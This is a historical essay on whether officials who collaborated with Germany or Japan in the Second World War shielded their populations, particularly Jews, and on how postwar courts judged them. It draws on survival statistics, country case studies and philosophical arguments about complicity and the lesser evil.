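After the war, leaders who had cooperated with Germany for different reasons often gave the same defence, that they had stayed in office to protect their people from something worse. At his trial in 1945, Pétain said that if he could not be the sword of the French, he had at least been their shield. The shield argument combines a factual claim, that people suffered less where their own leaders stayed, with a moral one, that the leaders were therefore right to stay.

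The persecution of the Jews is the best test of whether staying in office protected the population. No group needed protection more, Germany pursued them almost everywhere it had influence, and historians have good enough figures to compare countries.

### Survival rates and forms of rule

In *Swords or Shields* (2011), the political scientist Ethan Hollander estimated the share of each country's Jews that the Germans and their helpers deported or killed. The table gives his figures for eight countries, rounded.

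| Country | Who governed | Jews before the deportations | Deported or killed | Neither (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Own government until August 1943, then closer German control | 7,850 | 480 | 94 |
| Bulgaria | Own government, allied with Germany | 63,400 | 11,400 | 82 |
| France | Vichy government, alongside German occupation | 310,000 | 79,700 | 74 |
| Norway | German civil administration with Quisling's party | 1,700 | 790 | 54 |
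| Belgium | German military administration over Belgian civil servants | 65,700 | 34,800 | 47 |
| Netherlands | German civil administration over Dutch civil servants | 159,800 | 107,000 | 33 |
| Slovakia | Own government, a German client | 89,000 | 71,300 | 20 |
| Hungary | Own government, allied with Germany; occupied from March 1944 | 825,000 | 681,000 | 17 |

The last column is not quite a survival rate, because some deportees came back. Hollander also used the widest definition of who was Jewish. The historians Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, count deaths instead and start from 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands. On their figures, about 26 per cent of Jews survived in the Netherlands, 62 per cent in Belgium and 75 per cent in France. The three countries rank in the same order either way.

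Hollander concluded from a larger table covering most of German-dominated Europe that Jews had a better chance of survival where high state officials stayed in office and cooperated. Where Germany removed these officials, or they refused to serve, it used its own staff or obedient appointees, and fewer Jews survived. More than 90 per cent of the Jews of Poland and Serbia were killed. Local antisemitism was a poor predictor of survival. The Netherlands was arguably the least antisemitic country in Europe, while Romania's openly antisemitic government left about half of its Jews alive.

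Hollander describes several ways in which a collaborating government could get in the way of deportation:

- **Bargaining.** Germany usually would not risk losing a useful ally over the Jews. In February 1943, Bulgaria signed an agreement that referred to some 20,000 Jews. It handed over about 11,400 from land it had taken from Greece and Yugoslavia, and kept back nearly 50,000 in Bulgaria itself.
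- **Reluctance.** Politicians who were content to persecute Jews sometimes hesitated to help murder them, and deporting their own citizens at a foreign power's request could cost them support at home. Mussolini exempted war veterans, converts to Catholicism and members of his party from his anti-Jewish laws.
- **Inefficiency.** Officials carrying out someone else's policy often worked slowly or carelessly, which is the principal-agent problem again.
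- **Extortion.** Romanian leaders took bribes from Jews and taxed them more heavily than other citizens. They would have lost this income by deporting them.

A leader's staying in office could protect people even if the leader had no wish to protect them. In *The Banality of Judgment*, which he wrote after interviewing the convicted Vichy official Maurice Papon, Hollander says the protection was often accidental.

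### Did the form of rule make the difference?

Evidence from the eight countries only partly supports Hollander. The three without their own national government (the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway, where Quisling's ministers answered to Terboven) lost between 46 and 67 per cent of their Jews. The five that kept one, at least for a time, lost from 6 to more than 80 per cent.

Slovakia is the clearest exception. Tiso's government began deporting Jews in March 1942 and had handed over about 58,000 by October, nearly two years before German troops moved in. Its ministers had the authority to refuse, but they organised the trains and agreed to pay Germany 500 Reichsmarks for each person deported.

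Hungary supports Hollander's argument less clearly than his figures suggest. By his count, it lost 63,000 Jews, or 8 per cent, before the German occupation of 19 March 1944, and 81 per cent of the remainder afterwards. He describes this as a change from indirect to direct rule. But Horthy was still head of state that spring, with Hungarian ministers under him, and Hungarian gendarmes put more than 430,000 people on trains between mid-May and early July. Eichmann, who organised the deportations of Europe's Jews for the SS, had brought only a small staff to Budapest. Horthy ordered a halt in July, when most of the capital's Jews were still there. His order worked for some months, which supports the idea that a sitting leader could obstruct Germany, but also suggests that he might have done so in May.

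The question is also hard to answer because Germany chose the form of rule, for reasons that also affected how it treated the Jews. Its mild terms for Denmark made it easier for the Danish cabinet to stay, and the motives behind those terms delayed any action against Danish Jews. That delay could therefore have happened while the cabinet stayed in office even if the cabinet had done nothing to protect anyone.

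A comparison of the Netherlands and Belgium supports the same conclusion. Both cabinets fled and their civil servants stayed, yet the death rate among Jews in the Netherlands was about twice that in Belgium. Hitler hoped to win the Dutch over to Nazism and sent party men and a strong SS to govern them, whereas he left Belgium to generals who were more concerned with the war against Britain. Griffioen and Zeller emphasize most that the German police in the Netherlands ran the deportations almost entirely on their own authority. Helen Fein, whose earlier comparison Hollander builds on, similarly stressed how firmly the SS controlled each country in 1941.

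Geography and timing differed too. Danish Jews had neutral Sweden a short boat trip away, while Dutch Jews had to cross occupied Belgium and France to reach Switzerland or Spain. Hollander tested whether the date of the deportations mattered and found only a weak, statistically insignificant link, although with so few countries he could easily have missed a moderate one. Croes, in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, warns that national percentages hide large differences between people, towns and regions.

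### France: the police agreement of 1942

In June 1942, Eichmann planned to deport 40,000 Jews from France. Germany had about 7,400 police there, and the French state had about 100,000. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from a European network for Holocaust research, describes how Karl Oberg, the new SS and police leader in France, obtained French help by offering the French police more autonomy in the occupied zone if they took part in the deportations.

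Pétain, Laval and the police chief René Bousquet agreed to deliver Jews, but only those who were foreign or stateless. They were willing to include those in the unoccupied zone, where Germany had no troops. A record of the cabinet meeting of 3 July distinguishes French Jews from "the rubbish sent here by the Germans themselves".

In mid-July, French police arrested almost 13,000 people in the Paris region, using files that French officials had compiled in 1940–41. They held many of the families in the Vélodrome d'Hiver, the cycling stadium that gave the round-up its name. The police also took children who were French citizens, so they ignored the distinction between citizens and foreigners from the start. In August, Vichy handed over more than 10,000 people from the unoccupied zone.

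Church leaders in the south protested, and Pierre-Marie Théas, the bishop of Montauban, warned in a pastoral letter that the deportees faced the gravest dangers. The United States also applied pressure. In early September, Laval stopped the large-scale arrests. Germany had thirty trains ready for October, but Oberg left them unused, and Himmler, the head of the SS, supported him. They needed order in France, French help against the resistance, and the output of French factories.

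Over the whole occupation, ordinary French police arrested two in three of the Jews whom Germany deported from France. In the Netherlands, ordinary police arrested one in four of those deported, and in Belgium one in six. Griffioen and Zeller conclude that Vichy at first enabled Germany to deport more people than it could have managed alone, and later held the numbers down.

Whatever protection Vichy provided went mainly to Jews with French citizenship. By the usual estimates, nearly 90 per cent of them survived, compared with about 60 per cent of foreign Jews in France. The rate for foreign Jews is close to the 62 per cent survival rate in Belgium, where more than nine in ten Jews were foreigners and no government bargained for them. Jews with Belgian citizenship also received some protection, despite having no government to bargain for them. In July 1942 General Reeder, who wanted to avoid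 unrest, agreed with Himmler that these 4,000 or so Jews would stay in Belgium for the time being.

The halt in September is the best evidence that Vichy had the power to protect people, but it is awkward for Vichy's defenders. Laval suffered no serious penalty for refusing, so he might have been able to refuse in July, before French police had arrested some 23,000 people. His position was stronger in September, because he could point to the protests and had already met some of Oberg's demands. But a government trying to shield people would at least have tested how much it could refuse before it agreed.

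### Denmark: the government resigns

Danish ministers protected the country's Jews mainly by refusing to take the first steps toward persecuting them. They never made Jews register, declare their property or wear a badge, and Germany did not insist. At the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where German officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, the Foreign Office's representative recommended leaving Scandinavia out for the time being.

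After the cabinet resigned on 29 August 1943, the German commander declared martial law. On 8 September, Werner Best, the senior German civilian in Denmark, urged Hitler to use the state of emergency to deport the Jews. Hitler agreed nine days later.

According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Denmark*, Best then had second thoughts about the political consequences. He told Georg Duckwitz, a German naval attaché, about the planned round-up. Duckwitz and other Germans warned Danish contacts, who alerted the Jewish community. When German police began the round-up on the night of 1 October, they found few Jews at home, and the Danish police mostly refused to help the Germans. Over about a month, fishermen took some 7,200 Jews and 700 of their non-Jewish relatives to Sweden. Germany deported 470 people to the Theresienstadt ghetto, near Prague. Danish officials kept demanding information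 about the deportees, which probably deterred the Germans from sending them on to the killing centres. About 120 Danish Jews died, in Theresienstadt or while trying to escape.

The dates support Hollander. Germany deported no Danish Jews as Jews while the government was in office, and tried to deport all of them within five weeks of the government's resignation. The ministers did remove a protection by resigning, but their earlier refusals continued to help, because the Germans had no official register of Jews and no cooperative police. If the ministers had secured their three years in office by compiling such a register, the Jews would have been in much greater danger once the government fell.

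Few other countries could have repeated Denmark's rescue of its Jews. Denmark's Jewish population was small, neutral Sweden took everyone in, and German officials leaked the deportation plan. By October 1943, many Danes also believed that Germany would lose.

### The Netherlands: staying without power

The Dutch secretaries-general protested at first, citing the constitution and the Hague rules, but then cooperated with the anti-Jewish decrees. Most soon resigned or lost their posts, though not explicitly over the treatment of the Jews, and Seyss-Inquart replaced them with pro-German officials.

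Karel Frederiks, at the interior ministry, was one of the last to remain from before the war. In March 1942, Hanns Rauter, the SS and police chief, told him that the Jews no longer came under the Dutch civil service and that he would not tolerate any more interventions on their behalf. Frederiks protested in private but stayed in office.

Frederiks thought that if he left, a member of Mussert's party would take over the ministry, and he encouraged mayors to stay for the same reason. The Germans did appoint party members as mayors when posts fell vacant. Frederiks also saved lives by persuading the Germans, together with a colleague, to exempt a list of mostly prominent Jews from deportation. The two men housed them near the town of Barneveld. The Germans later sent this group to Theresienstadt too, but nearly all of its members, more than 600 people, survived.

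Meanwhile, lower officials were still helping to carry out German measures. In the spring of 1942, they helped send unemployed Jewish men to labour camps in the north and east of the country. The men thought this work would keep them out of Poland. In early October, on Rauter's orders, the Germans emptied the camps and rounded up the men's families at the same time. That month they deported almost all of these people, more than 12,000, to Auschwitz. They made up about 12 per cent of everyone deported from the Netherlands. A mayor who had stayed in office to keep a Nazi out could easily have had clerks who helped fill the camps. The Dutch still use the phrase "wartime mayor" for someone who holds on to a compromised post to prevent worse.

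This arrangement was particularly dangerous because the Netherlands had an efficient administration that kept working but no national government with the standing to refuse an order. Rauter had also reorganised the Dutch police to answer to him. Hollander's finding concerns officials who could bargain, so it does little to justify Frederiks's decision to stay after March 1942, when Rauter had told him that he had no say.

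### The replacement argument

Frederiks and the mayors relied on the replacement argument, the claim that someone worse would take the post if they resigned. It justifies staying only if four things are true:

1. The successor would do more harm.
2. The official reduces the harm by staying.
3. The official can tell when this is no longer so, and will then leave.
4. The help the official gives the conqueror does not outweigh the harm he or she prevents.

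The philosopher Hannah Arendt, in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), attacked the argument that officials should stay in office to prevent something worse. A German Jew who had fled in 1933, she was writing mainly about Germans who had served Hitler and later defended themselves this way. Officials in occupied countries had less choice about the regime, but they could reason the same way.

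#### Would the successor be worse?

A successor may have worse intentions and still do less damage. Suppose an experienced but reluctant official enables the Germans to find 80 of the 100 people they are looking for. An equally experienced fanatic would find 95, but one who had never run a registry might find only 60. If the two kinds of successor are equally likely, the official's resignation lowers the expected number found from 80 to 77.5. Arendt made a related point when she described the people who used this defence as mostly civil servants whose expertise the regime could not have done without.

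The official's successor might also be no worse. Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, examines the career of Bernhard Lösener, the specialist on Jewish affairs at the German interior ministry, who helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935. Lösener fought to narrow the legal definition of a Jew, and later claimed that a party zealot would have replaced him if he had quit. Luban questions this, because Lösener's superior partly shared his views and could have chosen someone similar.

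The argument also rests on two assumptions that are in tension. The official must be replaceable, because otherwise the work would stop when he left, but he must differ enough from his replacement for his presence to matter. Defendants after the war often pleaded only the first, saying that someone else would have done it if they had not. Arendt accepted this as a description of how bureaucracies work, but not as an excuse. She wrote that a court would ask the man why he became a cog in the machine, or went on being one.

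#### Does staying reduce the harm?

The question also arises for the Jewish councils, which the Germans set up to pass on their orders and, in many places, to help organise deportations. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Hannah Arendt argued that without this cooperation there would have been chaos and misery, but far fewer deaths. In *Aesthetics of Evil* (1963), a hostile review, the critic Lionel Abel asked what alternatives the council leaders had had. Arendt had written in 1951 that totalitarian rule left people a choice only between murder and murder. According to Abel, she told an interviewer that the leaders should have said they could not help people, and that the Jews should have gone underground. Abel objected that a whole people could not go underground.

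In *Judenrat* (1972), a detailed study of the Jewish councils of Eastern Europe, Isaiah Trunk concluded that whether councils took part in the deportations made no substantial difference to the final outcome. *The Development of Holocaust Research* places him in a small group of trained scholars among the survivors whose early studies have gained in reputation. Some council leaders obeyed every order, some gained time through work for the German army, some helped the underground, and some killed themselves. In much of the occupied Soviet Union, German units shot whole communities before a council could have changed anything.

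Trunk's conclusion is convincing for the East, where the Germans needed little cooperation and Jews had few places to hide. Arendt's is stronger for the West. About 30,000 Dutch Jews hid or tried to escape abroad, and roughly two thirds were never caught. Of the 107,000 whom Germany deported, only about 5,000 came back. This comparison doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had hidden, because those who hid tended to have money or non-Jewish friends, and large hiding networks appeared only after the strikes of spring 1943. But the Amsterdam council made the German deception easier. The Germans issued tens of thousands of provisional exemptions and later withdrew them group by group, which gave many people a reason to wait. In Belgium, after violent round-ups in the summer of 1942, most of the remaining Jews quickly went into hiding.

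Council leaders also acted under threat to their own lives and those of their families, unlike ministers and secretaries-general, who could usually have resigned. Arendt thought resigning was the right choice even for people who could not resist. She argued that in politics an adult who obeys is giving support, that no ruler can do anything without support, and that the regime could not have functioned if enough people had withdrawn theirs.

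This is a strong argument for a coordinated refusal like that of the Norwegian teachers. It applies less to a single official because, as Luban objects, very few others will leave office with him. If he is alone, he has to compare what he can prevent by staying with the modest effect of one resignation. He should also consider that colleagues may take his presence as a sign that nothing very unusual is happening.

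#### Can the official tell when to leave?

Arendt's best-known objection is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". She thought this was how the system worked, not merely a human weakness. The Germans introduced anti-Jewish measures gradually, and people accepted each one on the grounds that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

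An official can go wrong in this way even if his judgment at each step is sound. Suppose the occupier plans ten measures, and each does 10 units of harm if he carries it out and 12 if a successor does. Staying prevents 2 units of harm each time. After all ten, he has helped to do 100 units of harm, 20 fewer than if a successor had carried them all out. But if resigning at the start would have caused enough disruption to stop four of the measures, the successor would have done only 6 × 12 = 72. The official misses this because he considers only how his staying or leaving would affect the next measure.

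Luban tested Arendt's warning on two men who stayed, and found that it did not hold for either. Lösener shared some of the Nazis' racial views but kept opposing outright persecution. Helmuth James von Moltke, a lawyer with German military intelligence, spent the war pressing the army to obey international law, once alone against twenty-five, and died for his part in the resistance. Luban concludes that Arendt was too absolute. But these two men are unusual, and he does not claim that most officials would have kept their judgment as they did.

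Luban suggests that an official should stay only while he is trying to prevent something specific, has real freedom to act, and has allies or at least silent sympathisers. Otherwise, he should leave. Luban also warns of what James Thomson, who resigned from the American government over Vietnam, called the "effectiveness trap", in which an official keeps quiet to preserve his influence for a more important fight that never comes. By Luban's conditions, Frederiks had good reason to leave in March 1942, unless he could already see a way to save particular people. He found one later, with the Barneveld list, which makes him harder to judge.

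#### Does the help outweigh the harm avoided?

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, define complicity as voluntarily and knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong. The person need not share the wrongdoer's aims, so a reluctant registrar is complicit. But complicity can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. How blameworthy it is depends on how bad the wrong was, how freely and knowingly the person acted, how much they contributed, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

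One of their measures of contribution is "centrality". List every way in which the wrong might happen and give each a probability. Then:

centrality = probability of the ways that require this person's act ÷ probability of all the ways

Suppose that in June 1942 a mass round-up in Paris had a 50 per cent chance of happening with French police and French files, 20 per cent with German police and French files, 10 per cent with German police alone, and 20 per cent of not happening. The French police are necessary in 50 of the 80 cases in which it happens, a centrality of 0.63, and the files are necessary in 70, a centrality of 0.88. On these invented figures, the clerks who kept the card index contributed more in this sense than the policemen who made the arrests. Lepora and Goodin also consider how close an act is to the final wrong, which counts more heavily against the policemen.

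They describe most Vichy collaborators as "plan-takers", who followed Hitler's plan without affecting its content. The term fits a gendarme better than Laval or Bousquet. The French cabinet did not design the genocide, but it helped decide whom the police would arrest first and offered to hand over people from a zone that Germany did not occupy.

Lösener's record shows why it is hard to weigh the lives an official saved against the harm he did. Lösener claimed to have persuaded Himmler to spare 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages. Luban doubts that his advocacy was decisive, and points out that Lösener held the job for ten years but described only his occasional battles. His work on ordinary days also has to be considered. Luban argues that even if Lösener saved more people than he harmed, the good and the harm do not cancel each other out.

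Collaboration also harmed people the official never dealt with. Hollander stresses that Germany left collaborators in office because they served it faithfully in other matters, and that this service helped prolong the war and the killing elsewhere. Vichy's occupation payments, for example, helped Germany pay for the war. Nobody can say how many deaths in Poland or Ukraine that money made possible, but a minister who counted only the lives he saved in France left out most of the harm.

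Bulgaria and Vichy also protected some people by surrendering others. Such an exchange could save lives overall if Germany would otherwise have taken everyone. But Arendt cited a Talmudic rule that a community told to give up one man for its own safety must refuse. Most of the Jews whom Bulgaria and Vichy handed over lacked citizenship. They had no vote and few defenders in either country, and no say in the decision that surrendering them was the lesser evil.

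## How were collaborators judged?

Officials who said they had chosen the lesser evil soon had to defend that claim in court. Each liberated country carried out a purge through trials, dismissals and loss of civil rights. Some people stood trial under treason laws not written with a long occupation in mind, and others under laws that their parliaments passed only after the Germans had gone.

### How many people did the purges reach?

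The figures in brackets are rates per 100,000 inhabitants. Cases are files or registered suspects, except in Denmark, where they are arrests.

| Country | Cases | People punished | Prison sentences | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 311,000 (780) | 98,000 (250) | 40,000 (100) | 1,539 (3.8) |
| Norway | 93,000 (3,000) | 46,000 (1,500) | 17,000 (550) | 25 (0.8) |
| Denmark | 40,000 (1,000) | 13,500 (340) | Nearly all of those punished | 46 (1.2) |
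| Belgium | 405,000 (4,900) | 80,000 (960) | 48,000 (580) | 242 (2.9) |
| Netherlands | 425,000 (4,600) | 110,000 (1,200) | 51,000 (550) | About 40 (0.4) |

The French totals come from Bergère's *L'épuration en France*, and the numbers punished and imprisoned in the Low Countries come from Huyse's *Belgian and Dutch Purges after World War II Compared* (2009). For Denmark, Lyngholm and Lundtofte's *From Revenge to Probation Service* gives about 13,500 convictions, while Tamm's *Prosecution of War Criminals in the North* (2014) gives about 14,000 and also counts the executions. Norway's prison figure is the least reliable because it comes from HistoryCentral, a popular website. The Norwegian count of 25 executions excludes another 12 people whom Norwegian courts had condemned as foreign war criminals.

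Historians still quote an older set of imprisonment rates per 100,000: 94 in France, 374 in Denmark, 419 in the Netherlands, 596 in Belgium and 633 in Norway. In the newer totals, France is still far below the others, but the Netherlands is level with Norway. Researchers have also revised the French figures upwards. Rousso (1992) concluded in *L'épuration en France* that the usual sources underestimated the legal purge. Rouquet (1992) found in *L'épuration administrative en France après la Libération* that the number of purged civil servants was probably close to twice the accepted figure. Bergère now puts that number at 22,000 to 28,000. His count of executions is about double the older counts because it includes 769 ordered by military tribunals.

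France therefore imprisoned relatively few people but executed relatively many. It also had far more extrajudicial killings. Bergère's slides give an average of 2.08 summary executions per 10,000 inhabitants, more than five times the rate of legal executions. Some of the people most likely to receive long sentences had been killed before the courts opened.

*The Quislings* (2024), a study of the Norwegian trials, calls them the most extensive in Europe. That is true of these five countries if we count everyone punished, but Belgium imprisoned a slightly larger share of its people. Norway's total is high partly because its government in exile had outlawed membership of Quisling's party. Norway punished slightly more people than the party had members at its peak. Many received only fines and a loss of civil rights.

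In *Closing the Books*, the Norwegian political scientist Jon Elster compares more than thirty changes of regime, from ancient Athens onwards, to see why some new governments punish harshly and others hardly at all. He points to economic and political constraints, the desire for retribution, and party politics. He says he has no general theory, and the table shows why one would be hard to find. The Netherlands suffered a much harsher occupation than Denmark, yet it executed fewer people relative to its population.

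### What law had they broken?

French prosecutors had a treason law from before the war, but Vichy's officials had a good defence. Parliament had voted Pétain full powers, foreign governments had sent him ambassadors, and civil servants are supposed to obey the government. De Gaulle's provisional government responded with an ordinance of 9 August 1944, which declared the Vichy regime void from the start. It also held that the armistice had only suspended the fighting, so France had been at war with Germany throughout and helping Germany was still treason.

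Courts could have convicted almost the whole civil service on this reasoning. Every French judge but one had sworn an oath to Pétain, including those who now tried his ministers. In practice, the courts looked for people who had done more than their posts required. Commissions also disciplined officials without a trial. Bergère counts 209 prefects among those penalised, and 166 of them had to leave the service.

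The treason law, which prescribed death for helping the enemy, was also too severe for minor cases, such as a shopkeeper who had joined Doriot's party and gone to its meetings. On 26 August 1944 the government created the offence of national indignity, which covered anyone who had knowingly helped Germany or harmed the unity of the nation or the liberty and equality of the French. The penalty was national degradation, which barred a person from voting, holding public office, practising law, teaching, or running a newspaper or a large company.

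Since the offence had not existed during the occupation, it looked like retroactive punishment. Its drafters replied that it was not a criminal penalty. They argued that someone who had failed in a citizen's duties had made himself unworthy of a citizen's rights, and that the court merely recognised this. Their argument is hard to accept, because a teacher barred from her profession for ten years had certainly been punished. But without the offence, the courts would have had to charge such people with treason or let them go. About 95,000 people received the penalty, more than twice as many as went to prison.

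Denmark's difficulty was that its criminal code punished helping an enemy in wartime, but the country had never declared itself at war with Germany, and its government had encouraged a good deal of cooperation. Between 6,000 and 8,000 Danes volunteered for the Waffen-SS, and in 1941 the government allowed serving army officers to join them. After the liberation, parliament knowingly passed retroactive laws that set a minimum sentence of four years and brought back the death penalty. Tamm explains that supporters thought these laws necessary to satisfy the public's sense of justice and prevent private revenge, though he doubts whether the danger of revenge was real. The ministers who had signed agreements with Germany did not go to prison, although a farm labourer who had fought for Germany did.

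Norway's constitution forbids retroactive laws. The government in exile had issued decrees on treason during the war, so prosecutors could argue that the rules predated many of the acts, even if few people in occupied Norway could have read them. The Supreme Court faced the constitutional question most directly in the case of Karl-Hans Klinge, a German member of the Gestapo who had tortured 18 prisoners, some of whom died. He could be sentenced to death only under a decree issued in May 1945, after the torture.

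Nine of the eleven judges upheld the death sentence. Justice Reidar Skau reasoned that torture had already been a crime under the laws of war, and that the constitution was not meant to protect foreigners who attacked Norwegian society. The two dissenters thought the ban on retroactive law mattered most in extraordinary times. Skau's first argument applies to torture, which everyone knew to be criminal, but it would not justify punishing someone for joining a political party. The case for punishing party membership rested entirely on whether a decree from London was valid.

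### Pétain, Laval and Quisling

In April 1945 Pétain left German custody, crossed Switzerland and gave himself up at the French border. His trial before a special High Court began in Paris on 23 July. The prosecutor charged him with plotting against the republic and with intelligence with the enemy. Half of the 24 jurors came from the resistance, and the other half were members of parliament who had not supported him in 1940.

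Pétain read a statement saying that he had received power lawfully, that the court did not represent the French people, and that he had shielded them while de Gaulle fought on abroad. He then mostly refused to answer questions. The prosecution spent much of its time on the armistice and the vote of July 1940, so politicians of the republic used the witness stand to defend their own conduct. The deportation of the Jews took up little of the hearing. On 15 August the court sentenced Pétain to death, by 14 votes to 13 according to the usual account, but because of his age it asked that the sentence not be carried out. De Gaulle commuted it to life imprisonment, and Pétain died on an island off the Atlantic coast in 1951, aged 95.

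*Retribution Against Heads Of State And Prime Ministers* points out that leaders like Pétain could remember years when they were cheered by the same public that now demanded their deaths. This made Pétain's trial awkward for a country that had largely accepted him in 1940, though it did not make him innocent.

Laval had fled to Spain, which sent him on to Austria, where American troops handed him to the French. He wanted to argue every point of the charges and was good at it, but the authorities cut short the pre-trial investigation to finish before the elections of 21 October 1945. Jurors shouted insults at him, and he stopped attending. The court sentenced him to death on 9 October, after five days. On the morning of his execution he swallowed poison, and doctors pumped his stomach so that a firing squad could shoot him. There was plenty of evidence against Laval, but the court never tested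 his defence properly, and his supporters have cited this ever since.

Quisling's trial in Oslo, from 20 August to 10 September 1945, was more orderly. The charges included treason, his attempted coup of April 1940, complicity in the deaths of Norwegians whom his regime had executed or deported, and theft. He claimed that he had stepped in to save a country whose government had abandoned it. He denied inviting the invasion, but captured German papers recorded his meetings with Hitler in December 1939. The court sentenced him to death, the Supreme Court rejected his appeal, and a firing squad shot him on 24 October. His case was legally simpler than Pétain's because no parliament had voted him power and the king had refused to appoint him.

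### Chen Gongbo and Manuel Roxas

Wang Jingwei died in Japan in November 1944, so Chen Gongbo, his successor as head of the Nanjing government, stood trial instead. Chen had flown to Japan after its surrender, but China demanded his return. At his trial in Suzhou in April 1946, he read out a long defence. He said he had opposed setting up the government but joined it out of loyalty to Wang, and had then tried to keep as much as possible out of Japanese hands. The court sentenced him to death about a week later. He declined to appeal and was shot on 3 June.

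Zhou Fohai, the finance minister who had secretly worked with Chiang Kai-shek's intelligence service, also received a death sentence, which Chiang commuted to life imprisonment. The two men's different fates had little to do with what they had done for Japan.

In the Philippines, by contrast, Manuel Roxas became president after serving under Laurel. He had worked in the wartime government's food administration and had also been in touch with the resistance. When American troops reached him in April 1945, General MacArthur, an old friend, treated him as a liberated officer rather than a suspect. A special People's Court took on more than 5,000 collaboration cases, but it had few judges and convicted few prominent people. Roxas won the presidential election of April 1946, and in January 1948 he proclaimed an amnesty for political and economic collaborators that excluded those accused of crimes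 such as murder. Laurel never had to answer the more than one hundred counts of treason against him. He narrowly lost the presidential election of 1949 and won a Senate seat two years later.

Chiang had strong reasons to convict collaborators. Wang's government had used the name and flag of Chiang's party, and pardoning its leaders might have suggested that their claim had some merit. The communists were ready to accuse him of sheltering traitors. Roxas belonged to a small landowning and legal elite, much of which had stayed in office on Quezon's instructions, so prosecuting collaborators would have meant prosecuting his own colleagues. Filipino voters also had less reason to see cooperation with Japan as treason, because the sovereign it betrayed was the United States.

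### Who returned to public life?

Phibun of Thailand recovered fastest. The Thai government arrested him under a war crimes law of 1945, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1946 that the law could not apply to earlier acts and released him. He was prime minister again by 1948. The same objection had failed to save Klinge in Oslo, but Phibun still had friends in the army, and Britain and the United States were not pressing hard for a conviction.

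Many Europeans could also point to late resistance. Elster (2006), in *Redemption for Wrongdoing*, finds that many French and Norwegian collaborators asked for leniency on this ground. Bergère counts 3,184 people whom French civic courts convicted but then excused because of acts of resistance. In 1949, the High Court sentenced René Bousquet, who had negotiated the police agreement of 1942, to five years of national degradation. It cancelled the sentence at once for his services to the resistance, leaving him free to make a career in banking. In Norway, courts twice acquitted Knut Rød, the police official who had directed the arrest of Jews in Oslo, partly because he had helped the resistance. As Elster notes, the argument is weaker if the person resisted in order to earn leniency.

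Such outcomes were possible because the courts of the 1940s gave little weight to the persecution of the Jews. *The Quislings* reports that violence against Norway's Jews went unpunished in the vast majority of cases. Wouters and Zurné, in *Jodenvervolging en daderprocessen in België en Nederland (1944-1951)*, find that Dutch and Belgian trials of policemen and denouncers confirmed an existing consensus that local perpetrators were not fully responsible.

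The date of a trial mattered too. *Onverwerkt verleden* (Dhondt and Huyse, 1991) reports that Belgium's military courts had dealt with only about a fifth of their cases by the end of September 1945, and had delivered more than 80 per cent of the convictions by the summer of 1947. People sentenced to death then had to ask for a pardon, and those who asked later did better. *The ultimate punishment* (Luyten, Horvat and colleagues, 2023) examined the files of 1,214 people whom Belgian military courts tried in person and condemned to death. Between April 1946 and 1952, the military prosecutor's office advised against a pardon in 80 per cent of cases, but ministers commuted 81 per cent of the sentences.

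Of the 242 people executed in Belgium, 130 had chosen French as the language of their trial, which Luyten and colleagues cite against the legend that the executions were the state's revenge on Flemish nationalists. About nine in ten bore some responsibility for deaths, often because they had hunted down resisters, Jews or men avoiding forced labour. Twenty-seven had taken part in a single massacre, at Courcelles. Political leaders were rarely executed for their leadership alone. Tamm asks whether those who carried out crimes in Denmark and Norway suffered more than those who planned them. Judging by the Belgian files, the question seems to apply to Belgium too.

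Danish policy softened within months. In September 1945 Mogens Fog, a minister and former resistance leader, warned that long exclusion would breed a criminal "pariah caste" hostile to democracy. In June 1946 parliament halved the minimum sentence to two years and allowed early release. One prisoner, a former Waffen-SS volunteer serving four years, wrote to the police that a sentence "passed at such an early stage" should be reviewed. Only 26 per cent of convicted Danes served their full terms. France released its collaborators at a similar pace. The number in prison fell from more than 40,000 in early 1945 to under 1,000 in 1954, helped by amnesty laws in 1951 and 1953.

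### The second round of French trials

A French law of 1964 removed the time limit for prosecuting crimes against humanity. It was meant for Germans, but lawyers for victims' families later used it against Frenchmen who had escaped the first purge.

Paul Touvier ran the Milice's intelligence service in Lyon. Courts sentenced him to death in his absence after the war, but Catholic clergy hid him, and President Pompidou pardoned him in 1971. Police found him in a priory in Nice in 1989. Under French case law, a crime against humanity had to serve a state pursuing "ideological hegemony", and in 1992 a Paris court decided that Vichy had not been such a state. Prosecutors therefore had to show that Touvier was acting for Germany when he ordered seven Jewish hostages shot at Rillieux-la-Pape in June 1944. A jury convicted him in 1994. The case had to tie his crime to Germany at a time when historians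 were stressing how much Vichy had done on its own initiative.

Maurice Papon was a more typical official. From 1942 to 1944 he was secretary-general of the prefecture in Bordeaux, where his duties included Jewish affairs, and he later became head of the Paris police and a budget minister. In 1981 a newspaper published documents about his wartime work, but his trial opened only in October 1997. He claimed that he had stayed to limit the damage, saved people where he could and helped the resistance. In April 1998 the jury found him guilty of complicity in the arrest and detention of Jews but acquitted him of complicity in their murder, and the court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 2002 France's highest administrative court ordered the state to pay half the damages he owed, because the prefecture itself had been at fault.

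That ruling conflicted with the idea that Vichy had been legally void, which presidents from de Gaulle to Mitterrand had relied on to say that the republic had nothing to apologise for. On 16 July 1995, the anniversary of the Vélodrome d'Hiver round-up, President Jacques Chirac said that the French state had assisted the occupier's criminal madness and that France had done something irreparable.

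Pétain still has defenders. In April 2025 a Paris appeal court fined the far-right politician Éric Zemmour for saying that Pétain had saved French Jews. That November, a court overturned the mayor of Verdun's ban on a mass in Pétain's memory.

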